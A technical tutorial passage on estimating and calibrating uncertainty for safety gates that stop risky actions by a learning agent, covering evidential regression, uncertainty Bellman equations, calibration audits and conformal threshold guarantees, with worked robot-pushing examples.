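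Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets of the same size, trained an ordinary yes/no estimator on each, and used the variation in the predictions as a reference. Evidential estimators gave intervals that clearly differed from this reference, above all where there were no data. The regulariser made training more stable, but in effect it set a budget for the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points, and the designer chose the budget's size through λ.

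Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived what a large family of evidential classifiers learns with unlimited data. For a yes/no outcome with true risk p and the usual flat prior, the target is

Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ)

Again, the estimated uncertainty does not depend on the size of the dataset. With λ = 0.01, it is always what would be expected after exactly 100 observed pushes. If the true risk is 2 percent, the estimator settles at a mean of 2.9 percent with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and stays there even after a million pushes. A gate with a threshold of 2.4 percent would block these pushes forever, even though their true risk is below the threshold.

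Shen and colleagues conclude that such models can detect unfamiliar inputs but should not be treated as measures of uncertainty. They propose a form of *distillation*: training many models on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On image classification, this network detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary evidential methods, and its uncertainty fell as data accumulated. It still needs only one pass per decision, but the designer has to train the many models first.

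#### The replies

Defenders of evidential regression now mostly accept that a parameter is missing, but disagree about what to do about it. *ELECTRIC* (2026), on reconstructing medical CT scans, treats the four outputs as working quantities whose usefulness depends on their calibration, how well they track errors, and downstream results. This is a fair defence of a ranking score, but it doesn't justify a threshold on the epistemic variance that the designer sets in advance.

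*ELECTRIC* also describes an alternative in which the network predicts the size n, mean and scatter of an imaginary dataset, and Bayes' rule turns these into the four parameters. In the standard form of that update, n raises both ν and α, which removes the spare degree of freedom. But the likelihood then constrains n only through the shape of the curve, mainly the weight of its tails, and light tails in the data don't prove that the robot has made many pushes.

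Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, objects that a regulariser or prior picks one row of the table without adding any observation that favours it. Wang's solution is to measure the aleatoric variance separately. If V is the total variance from the Student-t fit and u is the measured aleatoric variance, then

β = (α − 1)u and ν = u / (V − u)

For the robot, this would mean repeating one push many times from the same starting position. If V = 5, α = 3 and the repeats give u = 4, the top row is the correct one, with β = 8 and ν = 4.

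Wang tested this on simulated CT scans, generating repeated noise for each object and training a separate output to predict the resulting variance from a single noisy image. On new objects, the predictions had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.95 with a reference from 400 repeats, though their magnitudes were less accurate. This identifies the split when the measurement can be repeated, but Wang claims nothing for unfamiliar inputs. The networks that produce V and the predicted u must extrapolate on those inputs, where the split matters most for gating.

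### Uncertainty several steps ahead

If an ensemble predicts only the puck's next position, its members can agree on where a push will send the puck even when the robot has no data about what happens from there. The gate should use the uncertainty in the value instead.

Suppose the arm must complete two pushes to earn a reward of 100, with no discount. The first push succeeds with probability either 0.7 or 0.6, and the second with probability either 0.5 or 0.4. All four combinations are equally likely, so the value before the first push is 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7. If the agent's estimate includes only the uncertainty about the first push, and fixes the value of the second at its average of 45, the variance is 5.1, less than a third of the correct figure.

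The *uncertainty Bellman equation* carries doubt backwards through time in the way that the ordinary Bellman equation carries reward. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, derive an exact version:

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² E[U(s′)]

U(s) is the epistemic variance of the value of state s. The expectation follows the policy and the average model p̄, and u(s) is a local term:

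u(s) = Var over p̄ of V̄(s′) − E over models p of (Var over p of V(s′))

V̄ is the average value across models. The left-hand variance includes both kinds of uncertainty about the next state, and the other term removes the part due to chance.

In the example, which uses the same numbers as theirs, the second push has a value of 50 or 40, so its variance is 25. The agent reaches it with an average probability of 0.65, so the equation carries back 0.65 × 25 = 16.3. Adding the local term of −0.6 gives 15.7. Earlier versions of the equation used the 5.1 as the local term and gave 21.3. This is too high because the variance from the second push should shrink roughly with the square of the probability of reaching it, but the equation shrinks it only in proportion to that probability. The exact local term subtracts the excess.

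For a gate, an overestimate is the safer error. But the equation assumes that uncertainties about different states are independent, and on the table they often aren't. If one unknown fact, such as how slippery the surface is, determines the outcome of both pushes, the only possible values are 35 and 24, and the variance is 30.3. Both versions of the equation give estimates below this, including the one meant as an upper bound.

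Such shared uncertainty is common in neural networks, because they generalise from one state to another. A follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), replaces the exact local term with an approximation that neural networks can learn. The resulting agent can seek or avoid uncertain values.

#### Training value networks to carry uncertainty

Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied networks that learn a value and its epistemic uncertainty together, without a model of the world. The collapse between data clusters was only the first of their findings. The random functions that keep ensemble members apart also disturb bootstrapped training. If the prediction is f + g, with g fixed, then training on the usual target amounts to training f on the altered reward

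r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

With r = 0, γ = 0.9, g(s, a) = 3 and g(s′, a′) = −2, the critic learns from a reward of −4.8 when the real reward is 0. Their remedy uses three networks. One learns the value from real rewards, another learns to cancel g on visited states, and the third carries forward whatever is left of g. On a simulated pole swing-up task, this made the uncertainty better at detecting unfamiliar states and more closely related to the actual error in the value.

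The networks also lost their ability to adapt. Uncertainty falls as the agent collects data, so the target keeps changing. In a maze, more and more units became inactive until the agent stopped reaching new places. Periodically mixing the weights with fresh random ones prevented this. With all the remedies, the agent covered more of two simulated environments than any rival method and matched the best in a third.

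These experiments tested exploration, where mistakes about uncertainty partly correct themselves because an agent that seeks out uncertain states soon collects the missing data. A gate whose estimate is too high prevents that correction by blocking the actions that would collect the data. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because it can lead a gate to allow an action that loses the puck, while an explorer would only miss some discoveries. The strongest version of the agent tested also sums absolute residuals, which gives a better signal for exploration but no longer represents a distribution over values. A gate could use this signal as a score, with a threshold fitted on data.

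### Choosing a method

An ensemble trained on resampled data, with a minimum set on its spread, seems the best starting point for most gates. The epistemic part of its uncertainty has a clear meaning, and the designer can test it by leaving a whole kind of situation out of the training data, such as every push on one table, and checking whether the members disagree about it. The other methods make sense when computing time is short or the danger lies several steps away.

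| Method | Cost | Main weakness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output alone | One pass | Can be tiny on unfamiliar inputs | Estimating chance in familiar situations |
| Ensemble | K networks, K passes | Members can share an error | Default choice |
| Ensemble with random functions | K networks, K passes | Needs a meaningful distance between inputs; disturbs bootstrapped targets | Position and speed data with gaps |
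| Dropout sampling | One network, K passes | Dropout rate sets the scale | Training K networks costs too much, and recorded outcomes are available |
| Evidential regression | One pass | Data don't identify the epistemic part | Ranking inputs under a tight time limit |
| Distilled ensemble | One pass, after training many models | Copies the ensemble's shared errors | Tight time limit, ample computing power for training |
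| Uncertainty Bellman equation | A learned model and an extra value network | Assumes independent doubts about different states | Danger several steps ahead |

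## Measuring and correcting calibration

An ensemble whose members disagree more where their predictions are less accurate can still estimate a risk of 1 percent when the true risk is 5 percent. A gate compares these estimates with a fixed threshold, so the designer has to check their values against outcomes the model was not trained on.

### How to audit an estimator

1. Divide the recorded runs into three parts, for training, recalibration and testing. Keep each run whole, because neighbouring steps of one run are almost copies of each other.
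2. Train the estimator on the first part, freeze it, and compute its prediction for every push in the third.
3. Group the test pushes by prediction and compare each group's predictions with what happened.
4. If they disagree, fit a correction on the second part and repeat step 3 with the corrected predictions.

The test runs should resemble the runs in which the gate will be used. They should also carry out pushes that the gate would stop, because a stopped push has no outcome to compare with the prediction.

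### Checking probabilities

The main tool for yes/no estimators is the *reliability diagram*. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes the usual construction, which sorts predictions into bins and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction. A calibrated estimator's points lie close to the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the data:

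ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in b − average prediction in b|

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part depends on how well the predictions separate losses from harmless pushes, so a good Brier score doesn't prove good calibration.

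All three can look excellent while the gate makes expensive mistakes. Suppose an audit of 10,000 pushes gives these results:

| Predicted risk | Pushes | Losses predicted | Losses observed | Observed frequency | Gate at 2.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 18 | 18 | 0.2% | Allows |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 30 | 6% | Allows |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 230 | 46% | Stops |

The estimator predicts 278 losses in total, and 278 occur. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls this average calibration and warns that subgroups may still be miscalibrated. The ECE is only 0.4 percentage points, but the gate allows 500 pushes whose actual risk is 6 percent. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 50, each of these pushes is worth −2.06 on average, while deferring is worth −0.2. The group with a predicted risk of 50 percent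 adds as much to the ECE, but its error is harmless because the gate should also stop those pushes at their actual risk of 46 percent.

The choice of bins can hide the problem completely. Ten bins of equal width put the 0.2 and 2 percent groups in the same bin, which has a predicted risk of 0.3 percent and an observed risk of 0.5 percent, both far below the threshold. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of samples have lower bias, but they do worse here. Nine bins would hold the 0.2 percent group and the tenth would hold everything else, with a predicted and an observed risk of 26 percent. If the 18 losses in the 0.2 percent group were spread evenly across its nine bins, the ECE would be exactly zero.

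*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the largest gap in any bin for risk-averse applications, because an average can hide large errors. With ten equal-width bins, the largest gap is 4 points, but it comes from the harmless 50 percent group. The Brier score of 0.0172 is no more helpful, because correcting the 2 percent group would lower it by less than half a percent.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the ECE falls as the sample grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so a fair comparison of two estimators needs test sets of equal size. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the ECE's binning can miss some kinds of miscalibration, and no method can estimate a closely related error consistently without assumptions about the data.

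For a gate, it seems best to put a bin boundary at the threshold and examine the bins just below it most closely. The 2020 work on reliability diagrams instead chooses the bins with isotonic regression, which can also correct calibration. In this audit, isotonic regression would keep the three groups separate.

A gap between predicted and observed risk may also be due to chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) draws bands that contain 90 percent of the curves a calibrated estimator would produce. If 500 pushes each had a true risk of 2 percent, the number of losses would fall between 5 and 15 more than 90 percent of the time. Thirty losses would therefore be clear evidence that the 2 percent estimate was wrong.

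### Checking a mean and a variance

An estimator of stopping distance predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. *Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes inside a stated interval, so about 95 percent should fall within 1.96σ of μ. The *squared standardised residual* is

z² = (y − μ)² / σ²

and should average 1. A higher average means that the predicted spreads are too small. The third measure is the NLL on test data, which has no target value and only serves to compare models on the same data.

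In the earlier example, where pushes end in two clusters 10 centimetres on either side of the edge, the prediction passes the first two checks. With a predicted mean of 9 and a variance of 19, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 17.5 centimetres. It covers every push that leaves the puck on the table, which is exactly 95 percent of pushes, and z² averages exactly 1. But the predicted risk of a fall is 2 percent and the true risk is 5 percent, because every outcome outside the interval is on the side where the puck falls.

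Averaging over different situations also hides errors. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) replaced a network's predicted standard deviations with random numbers between 1 and 10. After a standard recalibration on 6,000 samples, prediction intervals at every confidence level had almost perfect coverage, although the standard deviations were unrelated to the true noise.

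Their alternative sorts predictions into bins by σ and compares the predicted spread in each bin with the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

ENCE = average over bins of |root mean variance − RMSE| / root mean variance

This *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE) exposed the random spreads. It can still be zero if the model gives every push the same σ, so Levi and colleagues also report how much σ varies. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compared the common measures and found that they often disagree about the same recalibration. A researcher could therefore pick whichever shows an improvement. ENCE was one of the two most dependable measures in their tests, but it too would be zero for the two clusters.

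A gate's designer can avoid much of this by turning each predicted distribution into a probability of crossing the edge, then checking that probability with a reliability diagram. The two clusters would show up as a predicted 2 percent and an observed 5 percent. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) build a correction on the same idea, fitting one map for the probability of crossing a fixed threshold and another for how far beyond it the outcome lands. Across eight datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold, though it sometimes worsened overall accuracy scores. The gate needs only the first map if any fall loses the puck.

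### Three corrections

*Temperature scaling* suits a yes/no network that is too confident. It divides the network's raw score by a number T before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(score / T)

The designer picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on the recalibration data. A score of −6 means a risk of 0.25 percent. If T is 2, the score becomes −3 and the risk 4.7 percent, so the gate now stops the push.

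Temperature scaling divides the critic's score by a constant T before applying the sigmoid, so a score of 0 gives 50 percent for any T. This makes it unsuitable for a critic whose training batches contained too many violations. If half the training steps were unsafe but only 1 percent of steps in deployment are, the critic will output 50 percent for a step whose actual risk is 1 percent. *Platt scaling* fits sigmoid(a × score + b) instead, and in this example a = 1 and b = −4.6 would correct the error.

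*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk:

1. Sort the recalibration pushes by score and give each its outcome, 0 or 1, as its value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a block and give the block their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole blocks, until the values never fall.
4. Give each new push the value of the block that matches its score.

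Outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1. Even this small example overfits, since two pushes without a loss are enough to give the lowest scores a risk of exactly zero. The map always assigns zero risk to scores below that of the lowest-scoring loss, however few pushes were recorded there, so the gate will allow every push in that range. Adding an imaginary loss and an imaginary success to each block prevents this.

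*Variance scaling* multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one number s. The average Gaussian NLL then depends on s through

log s + (average of z²) / (2s²)

which is lowest when s² equals the average of z². If squared standardised residuals average 4, the designer should double every standard deviation. A push with a predicted mean 10 centimetres from the edge and a σ of 4 has a predicted risk of 0.6 percent. With a σ of 8 the risk is 10.6 percent, and the gate stops the push.

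The designer should look at the largest residuals before doubling the spreads. One push in 1,000 that lands 55 standard deviations from its mean can raise the average of z² from 1 to 4. In that case the other 999 spreads were right, and the outlier needs a separate explanation.

Levi and colleagues tested variance scaling on a network that locates objects in road scenes. Before scaling, the ENCE of the network's four outputs ranged from 12.6 to 25.4 percent. Scaling factors of 1.1 to 1.2 lowered that range to between 4.7 and 8.4 percent. An isotonic method did better than scaling on two outputs and worse on the other two.

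A flexible map can do much worse. Jordahn and colleagues tested both corrections on networks that predict a person's age from a photograph, using 2,410 held-out photographs. The table gives the test NLL (lower is better).

| Training method | No correction | One scale factor | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.86 |
| Alternative outputs | 54.9 | 3.41 | 9.23 |
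| β-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 | 6.57 |
| Faithful | 104 | 3.60 | 4.25 |

The isotonic map had to learn variances from single squared residuals, which are very noisy. A block that contains a few small residuals by chance gets a tiny variance, and one ordinary error on a new photograph then produces a huge NLL. The extra flexibility helped on California house prices, where isotonic regression improved the ordinary Gaussian network's NLL to 0.415, compared with 0.546 for a single factor.

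When choosing how many parameters to fit in recalibrating a gate, the number of losses in the data is a better guide than the number of pushes. Ten thousand pushes with a 1 percent loss rate contain only about 100 losses, and most of those may have scores too high to provide any information about the range near the threshold. With so few losses, fitting one or two parameters is safer.

### Recalibrating while the agent learns

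A correction fitted once goes out of date when the estimator keeps learning. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put recalibration inside the training loop. Their agents learn a model that predicts the next state, and plan with it:

1. Run the agent and add the new transitions to all earlier ones.
2. Split the transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
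3. Train the model on the training set.
4. Fit a recalibration map R on the calibration set.
5. Plan with the recalibrated model, and return to step 1.

For continuous states, R(p) is the share of outcomes at or below the model's p-th quantile. If 20 percent of outcomes fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile, R relabels that point as the 20th. For a gate, this would show that pucks stop close to the edge more often than the model predicts.

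The first experiments used *contextual bandits*, in which an agent sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward. The agent picks the option with the highest plausible reward, so its choices depend on the spreads it predicts. The table shows total reward over 2,000 examples, averaged over ten trials.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Recalibrated | Best possible |
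|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 | 1,210.3 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 | 1,174.6 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 | 1,676.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1,200.0 |

Recalibration made no real difference on the synthetic data, where the agent's linear model was adequate. It helped on the four real datasets, although the Mushroom result is uncertain, with error margins of more than 150 on both scores. Even the recalibrated agents stayed far below the best possible reward, because a linear model can't represent these problems well.

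The second task was ordering perishable goods, with sales data for the 100 best-selling items at an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network with dropout sampling predicted demand for the next five days, and the agent used those predictions to plan its orders. The penalty was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but couldn't buy.

| | Recalibrated | Uncalibrated | Fixed rule (1.5 × expected demand) |
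|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units out of stock | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total penalty | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

These totals imply an 18 percent improvement from recalibration, though Malik and colleagues report 14 percent in their text. The recalibrated agent wasted more than twice as much food but still did better because it ran out of stock much less often. Better calibration improves the trade-off the designer specified, which may make one kind of accident more common.

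The third experiment covered three simulated control tasks. The agent predicted the next state with an ensemble and refitted a small recalibration layer for each state variable after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed. In a pole-balancing task, the recalibrated predictions were clearly better early in training and about the same later. The early improvement is encouraging for gates, which have the least data at the start.

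Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy. This result has limited use because, as they acknowledge, calibration doesn't guarantee a useful model, and a model may work well without it if it ranks actions correctly. None of their experiments included a gate or counted irreversible accidents. The loop also mixes old and new transitions in its calibration set, so a gate recalibrated the same way would be partly adjusted for situations the current policy no longer encounters.

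### Bellman calibration

A critic that learns from bootstrapped targets is harder to audit, because the data may contain single steps with no record of how things ended. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only those steps. A value predictor v is *Bellman calibrated* for a policy π if

v(S) = E_π[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)]

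where R is the reward and S′ the next state. Among states with the same predicted value, the average target must equal that value. The same condition works for a safety critic if one groups state-action pairs by score. For pushes that score 0.02, the average of the one-step targets should be 0.02.

The true value function always passes the test, but so do some inaccurate ones. Suppose half the pushes that score 0.02 have a true value of 0 and the other half have a true value of 0.04. If the critic's later values are right, the average target is 0.02 and the critic passes. A gate with a threshold of 0.024 would then allow all of these pushes, including the half whose true value is above the threshold.

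#### Estimating it from another policy's data

The recorded steps often come from a different policy b, such as a cautious operator. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore replace each simple target with

Y = Σ over a of π(a | s) q(s, a) + w × [r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a)]

The first term is a learned model q's estimate of the target under π. The second term corrects that estimate with the recorded step, using the weight w = π(a | s) / b(a | s). If the operator made hard pushes 10 percent of the time and the new policy makes them 50 percent, each recorded hard push gets a weight of 5. The average of Y is correct if either the weights or q is correct.

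The auditor then groups states by predicted value and compares the average Y in each group with the prediction. Squaring the observed gaps would count random noise as miscalibration, so van der Laan and Kallus instead multiply each state's gap by the gap predicted for it from the other states.

One correction sorts states into bins by original score and replaces each bin's value with its average target. It then recomputes the targets from the new values and repeats the process. In one simulation where the rewards changed after training, a correction fitted on only 100 recent steps cut the squared error of the values by 37 percent.

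#### What it can't repair

All states in a bin end up with the same value, so the correction can't separate the safe pushes from the dangerous ones in the example above. Van der Laan and Kallus state the limit as a bound:

value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the original scores. C measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the data, and is 1 if there is no drift. With γ = 0.99, no drift and no refinement error, a calibration error of 0.001 could still allow a value error of 0.1, which is four times the gate's threshold.

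The method needs logged data on the actions π takes. If the operator never made a hard push, reweighting cannot supply the missing outcomes. Calibrating a Q-function directly needs fewer weights, but the result holds only for the kinds of state and action in the log. The discount also remains, so even a perfectly corrected critic underweights distant losses.

On recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recommended version cut Bellman calibration error to between 77 and 79 percent of its original value. The squared error against the one-step targets was almost unchanged, at 1.002 times the original, and the error in estimated policy returns fell only slightly, to 0.978 times the original. The critic's values became more consistent with each other, but there is little sign that they became more accurate. For a designer who has complete runs, comparing the critic with observed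 outcomes is a better check.

### When failures are too rare to count

If each of 3,000 independent pushes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the puck, the chance of no losses at all is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a loss support a loss rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. A clean record of 3,000 pushes therefore rules out loss rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. A single loss in the 3,000 would raise that bound to about 1 in 630.

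This is enough for some gates. At the 2.4 percent threshold, 124 pushes without a lost puck in the bin just below it would show that the bin's average risk is acceptable. If the penalty for losing a puck is 500 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.24 percent and the bin needs about 1,250 such pushes. Supporting a predicted risk of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000, all from situations with that prediction. A guarantee on the threshold can pool all the allowed pushes, but their number still limits how low a loss rate it can support.

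Checking that a low estimate is accurate takes more data than checking that the risk is acceptable. Suppose the estimator predicts a loss rate of 0.1 percent, or three losses in 3,000 pushes. If the true rate is 0.2 percent, an auditor would still see three or fewer losses about 15 percent of the time.

The pushes also have to be independent. Suppose the robot makes 100 pushes on each of 30 tables, and the outcome depends on whether the table is slippery. At worst, the 3,000 pushes then count as only 30 trials, enough to support a rate below about 10 percent for a new table. Adding tables would help far more than adding pushes on the same ones.

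Near misses are more common than losses, so they can help in checking an estimator of stopping distance. An auditor may have hundreds of pucks that stopped within 3 centimetres of the edge and none that fell. The auditor can use these to check whether the predicted distribution is accurate near the edge, but the estimated chance of a fall still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

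## Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Recalibration needs recorded failures, and there may be too few of them to correct a badly scaled score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports such a score for a robot that tipped an opaque bottle filled with rice. A model that used only camera images gave a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

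A designer can still limit the harm by using the score only to rank actions and choosing the threshold from held-out outcomes. A poor ranking then makes the gate stop more actions, but it doesn't raise the limit on harm.

### Harm per proposed action and harm among executed actions

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 pushes, the gate lets 100 through, and 5 of those lose the puck. Harm per proposed action is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent. Harm among executed actions is 5 in 100, or 5 percent. The execution rate links the two:

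harm per proposed action = execution rate × harm among executed actions

The rate of harm per proposed action determines the expected number of accidents. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, make this point about choosing whom to treat. If the limit on harm per person is α, a policy applied to m people harms at most mα of them on average. They also note that treating people at random with probability α meets the limit trivially. Likewise, a gate that allows a random 1 percent of pushes meets a 1 percent limit even if every push would lose the puck.

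To trust the gate's approval, an operator needs to know how often executed actions are harmful. In *CORA*, a gate for agents that operate phone apps, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) limit harm per proposed action but describe the result as a limit on executed actions. With a 1 percent budget, they write, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". But if the gate lets through a tenth of all proposals, that budget allows up to 10 percent of executed actions to be harmful.

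### Limiting harm per proposed action

*Conformal risk control* limits harm per proposed action on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any bounded loss that shrinks as the system becomes more cautious. For a gate, it works as follows:

1. Collect n proposed actions that the estimator did not train on, and record the score and the outcome of each.
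2. For every candidate threshold τ, count the harmful actions that the gate would let through. Call this number h(τ).
3. Choose the loosest threshold for which

(h(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 actions and a budget of 1 percent, h(τ) can be at most 9. The designer sorts the harmful actions by predicted risk, from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold just below the tenth action's risk.

To see why this works, suppose the designer already knew the outcome of the next proposed action. The designer would then have 1,000 outcomes and could choose the loosest threshold that lets through at most 10 harmful actions. If the actions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, the next action is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is harmful and gets through is therefore at most 10 in 1,000.

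The designer doesn't know the outcome of the next action, so the rule counts that action as harmful, making it one of the 10. This leaves room for 9 among the recorded actions. The resulting threshold is never looser than the one the designer would set if the outcome were known. A stricter threshold never lets through more harm, so the 1 percent limit still holds.

The argument doesn't depend on the scale of the score. With the badly calibrated score from the earlier example (0.51 for losing pushes, 0.49 for harmless ones), the rule lets through every harmless push and no others. It blocks every push when it uses the calibrated score, which is 0.20 for all of them.

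The budget has to suit the amount of data and how often actions are harmful. If 9 of the 999 actions are harmful, the gate allows every action under a 1 percent budget. With fewer than 99 actions, no threshold meets a 1 percent budget, even if none is harmful.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 999 actions and a 1 percent budget, about 46 percent of calibration sets give a threshold whose true harm rate is above 1 percent, and one in 20 gives a rate above about 1.6 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they set a 10 percent limit on the share of tumour pixels an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

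*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a construction that improves on any valid rule of this kind. It still requires that a more cautious action never does more harm and that the most cautious one always meets the limit. Both requirements fail when a puck is already sliding toward the edge, because a stricter gate may block the action that would save it. Angelopoulos and colleagues can fix the first failure by counting, at each threshold, the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. They can't fix the second, so no choice of threshold can help until the designer provides a safer fallback.

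### Limiting harm among executed actions

The share of executed actions that are harmful can rise as the gate gets stricter. If a gate lets through 100 actions and one is harmful, the rate is 1 percent. If a stricter threshold keeps the harmful action and only nine others, the rate rises to 10 percent. The argument for conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) identifies the random number of accepted actions in the denominator as a further difficulty.

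*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a gate for agents that use software tools, uses Hoeffding's inequality instead. If a threshold lets through n calibration actions, the chance that their observed harm rate R̂ is below the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

A designer who compares K thresholds has K chances of being misled. To keep the total chance below δ, the designer allows each threshold a chance of δ/K, which is known as a *union bound*. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ/K and solving for t gives the rule

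R̂ + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that satisfies this rule has a true harm rate of at most ε, so the designer can pick the loosest one.

With 20 thresholds and 90 percent confidence, ln(K/δ) is about 5.3. Getting the margin down to 0.01 takes 5.3 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 executed actions. An observed harm rate of 0.4 percent would then support a limit of 1.4 percent. (In a simulation with 40,000 records, this margin kept Zhang and colleagues from certifying any limit below 1.4 percent.)

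Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little the observed rate of a rare event varies. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2021) uses the exact binomial probability for yes/no outcomes. If the true harm rate were 1.4 percent, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer harmful actions in 1,000 would be about 0.2 percent. That is below the 0.5 percent error probability allowed for each of the 20 thresholds, so 1,000 executed actions are enough to support the same limit.

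*Learn then Test* also avoids dividing δ by the number of thresholds. The designer tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, using the full δ of 10 percent for each, and stops at the first failure. If no executed actions are harmful, a threshold then needs 95 of them to pass at a limit of 2.4 percent, instead of 219. The designer has to fix the order before looking at the calibration outcomes. The search should also start at a threshold that lets through enough actions to pass its test, because a failure at the first test ends the search.

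| | Conformal risk control | Testing each threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Harm per proposed action | Harm among executed actions |
| Strength of the guarantee | On average over calibration sets | With a chosen confidence |
| Smallest sample without harm for a 2.4 percent limit | 41 proposed actions | 95 to 219 executed actions |
| Main assumption about the data | Exchangeable actions | Independent actions from one distribution |

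### What the guarantees assume

Either guarantee, like an audit, requires a frozen estimator and held-out outcomes, including those of actions the gate would stop. Zhang and colleagues use only one action from each run to keep the records independent.

The guarantee also requires future proposals to resemble the recorded ones, and a small change in wording can make them differ. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions. OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6 percent of simulated tasks with the exact wording used in training, but in only 47.6 percent with paraphrased instructions. A threshold chosen from runs with the original wording would carry no guarantee for users who phrase their requests differently.

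Even a modest change can raise the limit a lot. Suppose the recorded actions come from one distribution and the next action comes independently from another. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Conformal risk control then limits harm to α + d, so a limit of 1 percent becomes 6 percent when d is 0.05.

### How learning breaks the guarantee

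As an agent learns, the distribution of actions it proposes changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated on one policy's runs is valid only for that policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin at each update by a bound on how much the policy change could raise the prediction error. This works if the designer knows how sensitive the error is to the policy. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) recalibrates continually on data from the current episode. Such a method adjusts after errors occur, which is acceptable for prediction errors but not for irreversible failures such as losing a puck.

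Learning also favours actions whose risk the estimator has underestimated. Suppose the agent has ten candidate actions, each with a true risk of 5 percent, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.9 percent. With a threshold of 2.4 percent, the gate would let through a given action about 10 percent of the time, but the safest-looking of the ten about 64 percent of the time.

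The error comes from picking the lowest of the ten estimates, each of which is unbiased on its own. It grows with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the lowest estimate would average about zero.

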